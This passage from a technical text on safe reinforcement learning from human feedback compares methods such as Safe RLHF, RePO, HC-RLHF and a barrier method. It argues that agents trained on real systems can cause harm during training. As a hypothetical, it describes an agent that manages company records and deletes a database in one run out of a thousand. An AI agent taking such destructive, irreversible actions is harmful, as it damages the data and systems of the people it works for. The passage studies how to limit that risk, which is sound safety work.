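For a chatbot trained in a laboratory, usually only the final model has to be safe. During training, software scores most of the responses and no user sees them, so a harmful answer to a test prompt does little damage. It may also be useful, since developers need such examples to train a cost model. The main exception is the harm to people who label the responses, and Dai and colleagues held regular meetings to support their labellers' mental health. Under these conditions, violations during training are not a serious objection to the Lagrangian method.

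This changes when an agent learns by acting on real systems, for example by sending emails, changing files or controlling a robot. Every policy it uses during training can cause harm, so testing only the final model is too late. Safe RLHF, RePO and HC-RLHF do not guarantee safe intermediate policies. The barrier method for human feedback in the previous section does, but it limits only their expected cost.

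For such agents, a limit on the average also gives weak protection. Suppose the limit allows an agent that manages company records to delete a database by mistake in at most one run out of a thousand. Even if every policy during training met this limit exactly, 10,000 training runs would delete about ten databases.
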